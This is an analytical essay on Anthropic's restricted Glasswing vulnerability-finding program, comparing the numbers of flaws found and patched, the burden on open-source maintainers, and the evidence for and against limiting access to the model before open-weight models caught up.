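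When the open-weight model K3.1 Pro reached Mythos-level hacking in October, a stronger closed model was already in use, and defenders with access to it still had a lead. Each such jump in closed models gives those defenders a new lead until open-weight models catch up. If the lag of 4 to 7 months holds, an open-weight model as good as GPT-6 Astra will arrive between January and April 2027.

### What defenders did with the time

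Outsiders can measure only one of Project Glasswing's two parts. Anthropic searches open-source software for flaws and publishes a count of what it finds, but partners search and fix their own software without reporting totals.

The partners' results look good, though Anthropic chose which ones to publish. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two Firefox versions earlier. Cloudflare, which handles a large share of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. A release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches.

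The open-source record is much less encouraging. The November figures below come from Anthropic's (2026) dashboard. The May figures come from Anthropic's update on Glasswing and from a copy of the dashboard's text posted to a mailing list at Openwall (2026), a security project.

| Open-source flaws | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
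| Patched, as far as Anthropic knew | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports a harsher count of Anthropic's public ledger by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. Of the ledger's 7,349 entries, only 217 were marked as fixed. Anthropic had sent another 4,866 to maintainers without a recorded fix and had not yet reported 193. The rest were duplicates (1,654) or withdrawn (419).

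Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that the two counts of fixes differ because the 629 includes every reported flaw for which a maintainer has since released a fix, whether or not the maintainer replied to Anthropic. The 217 includes only entries marked "fixed" in the ledger. The larger figure better measures how much safer the software has become, but it is still small compared with the nearly 38,000 candidates. Cornelißen also points out that VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities, which may explain its sharp tone.

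Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a bug that Anthropic had listed twice, so the jump in duplicates from 2 in September to more than 1,600 is evidence of poor bookkeeping. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) instead treats the jump as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic delayed reporting them. Garrity's earlier post, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), offers better evidence for that concern. It found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

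VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. That may be right, but a successful program would also produce a low number, because defenders would fix flaws before attackers could use them.

### Why finding outruns fixing

A model can search thousands of programs for flaws at once, but people have to do most of the work after that. Somebody has to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is and write a report. A maintainer, often a volunteer, has to design a patch that doesn't break anything else. Then every user has to install it.

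The first queue is at Anthropic, where candidate vulnerabilities wait to be checked. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates, or about 17%, and confirmed 94% of those. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company was still limited by how many of its models' findings people could check. The new service, OSS Scanner, sends unreviewed reports directly to projects that ask for them.

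This moves the backlog to the maintainers. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, assessed 25 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and the other six were low-severity. One project is a small sample, but the models do seem to overrate severity. Of the flaws that both rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Some maintainers had already asked Anthropic in May to slow down.

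Between May 22 and November 2, the models added about 91 candidate flaws a day, while maintainers released about three patches a day. At that rate, maintainers would take almost four years to clear the 4,458 flaws that were reported but not yet patched in November. The actual time should be shorter, since many of the reports were recent and some are false alarms. But the backlog was growing while the restriction was supposed to shrink it.

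AI could also speed up patching, but so far it is not as good at this. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, had GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 write patches for six serious and complex flaws. The models rarely closed every route to the flaw without changing how the program behaved. They often blocked only some routes, or added a check that passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place. Six difficult flaws are not typical of all software, and newer models may do better.

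These delays use up most of a short window. In May, Anthropic said serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, though that figure can include only flaws that had already been patched. Landolt and colleagues use 63 days for remediation, which brings the total from report to protection to about 77 days. A maintainer therefore had to receive a report by about August 7 for users to be protected by October 23. More than half of the reports in Anthropic's ledger went out after Garrity's September count, too late to meet that date on these averages.

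### Does restriction handicap defenders?

After the June order took both of Anthropic's models offline, a group of security leaders called on the government to lift it. They argued that limits on access put defenders at a disadvantage, according to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*. The same objection applies to a developer's own list of approved partners. A hospital or a small software company that isn't on the list still has to defend itself, and intelligence services that attack it may have tools of their own.

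Anthropic's own figures give this objection some support. In spring it sold a code-scanning product that ran on Opus 4.7, a publicly available model. In three weeks, customers used it to patch over 2,100 flaws, more than three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched from Anthropic's reports by November. Anthropic says this was mainly because companies were fixing their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteers. The flaws may have been less serious, but people who could act on the results made more repairs with a weaker model.

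The argument against open access is that it would help attackers first. Landolt and colleagues estimate that if both sides have Mythos Preview, the attacker finishes an exploit about three weeks before the defender ships a patch. Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has also warned that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). A criminal can run an agent on a stranger's network and accept the damage if it makes a mistake, but a hospital can't take that risk with its own network.

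Attackers' behaviour this autumn fits neither side very well. On November 3, the NCSC's chief said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) adds that the attackers used cheap open models or illegal resellers, and that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new.

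Holding back Mythos could not have prevented those attacks, because the attackers didn't need it. The victims didn't need it either, because the weaknesses they had to fix were already known.

The objection is therefore strongest for organizations that own their code and have the staff to repair it, because giving them the model sooner would probably have produced more fixes. It is much weaker for outside bug hunters who send reports to overworked volunteers, since more reports would only lengthen the queue. Anthropic's service that scans customers' code with Mythos helps the first group at little extra risk, but it did not launch until August, four months into the window.

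### Which measurements would decide it

The most direct test would be to run K3.1 Pro, the model that closed the window, on the April versions of the programs that Mythos Preview had searched, and count how many of the confirmed flaws it finds. Those are the flaws that the restriction gave defenders time to fix. The benefit is the share of them that users had patched on their machines by October 23. Suppose K3.1 Pro finds 400 of 1,000 confirmed flaws. The restriction did a great deal of good if users had patched 300 of those 400 by then, but mostly delayed the problem if they had patched 40.

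Anthropic admitted one group of organizations in April and another in June, so comparing them could show how much waiting harmed defenders. If the early group had far fewer serious flaws left in October than similar organizations in the later group, each month of waiting did real harm. If both groups had about as many, lack of access to the model wasn't what held defenders back. The comparison would have to account for Anthropic picking the most important, and probably the best staffed, organizations first.

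Comparing attack records from before and after October 23 would show whether the restriction had been preventing attacks. Investigators would need to count attacks that use previously unreported flaws separately from those that use known ones. A sharp rise in attacks using unreported flaws would mean that attackers had lacked the ability and now have it. If attackers keep using known flaws, the restriction prevented little, and the security leaders who objected in June have the better case. The NCSC's November report came too soon to tell, only a month after K3.1 Pro's release.
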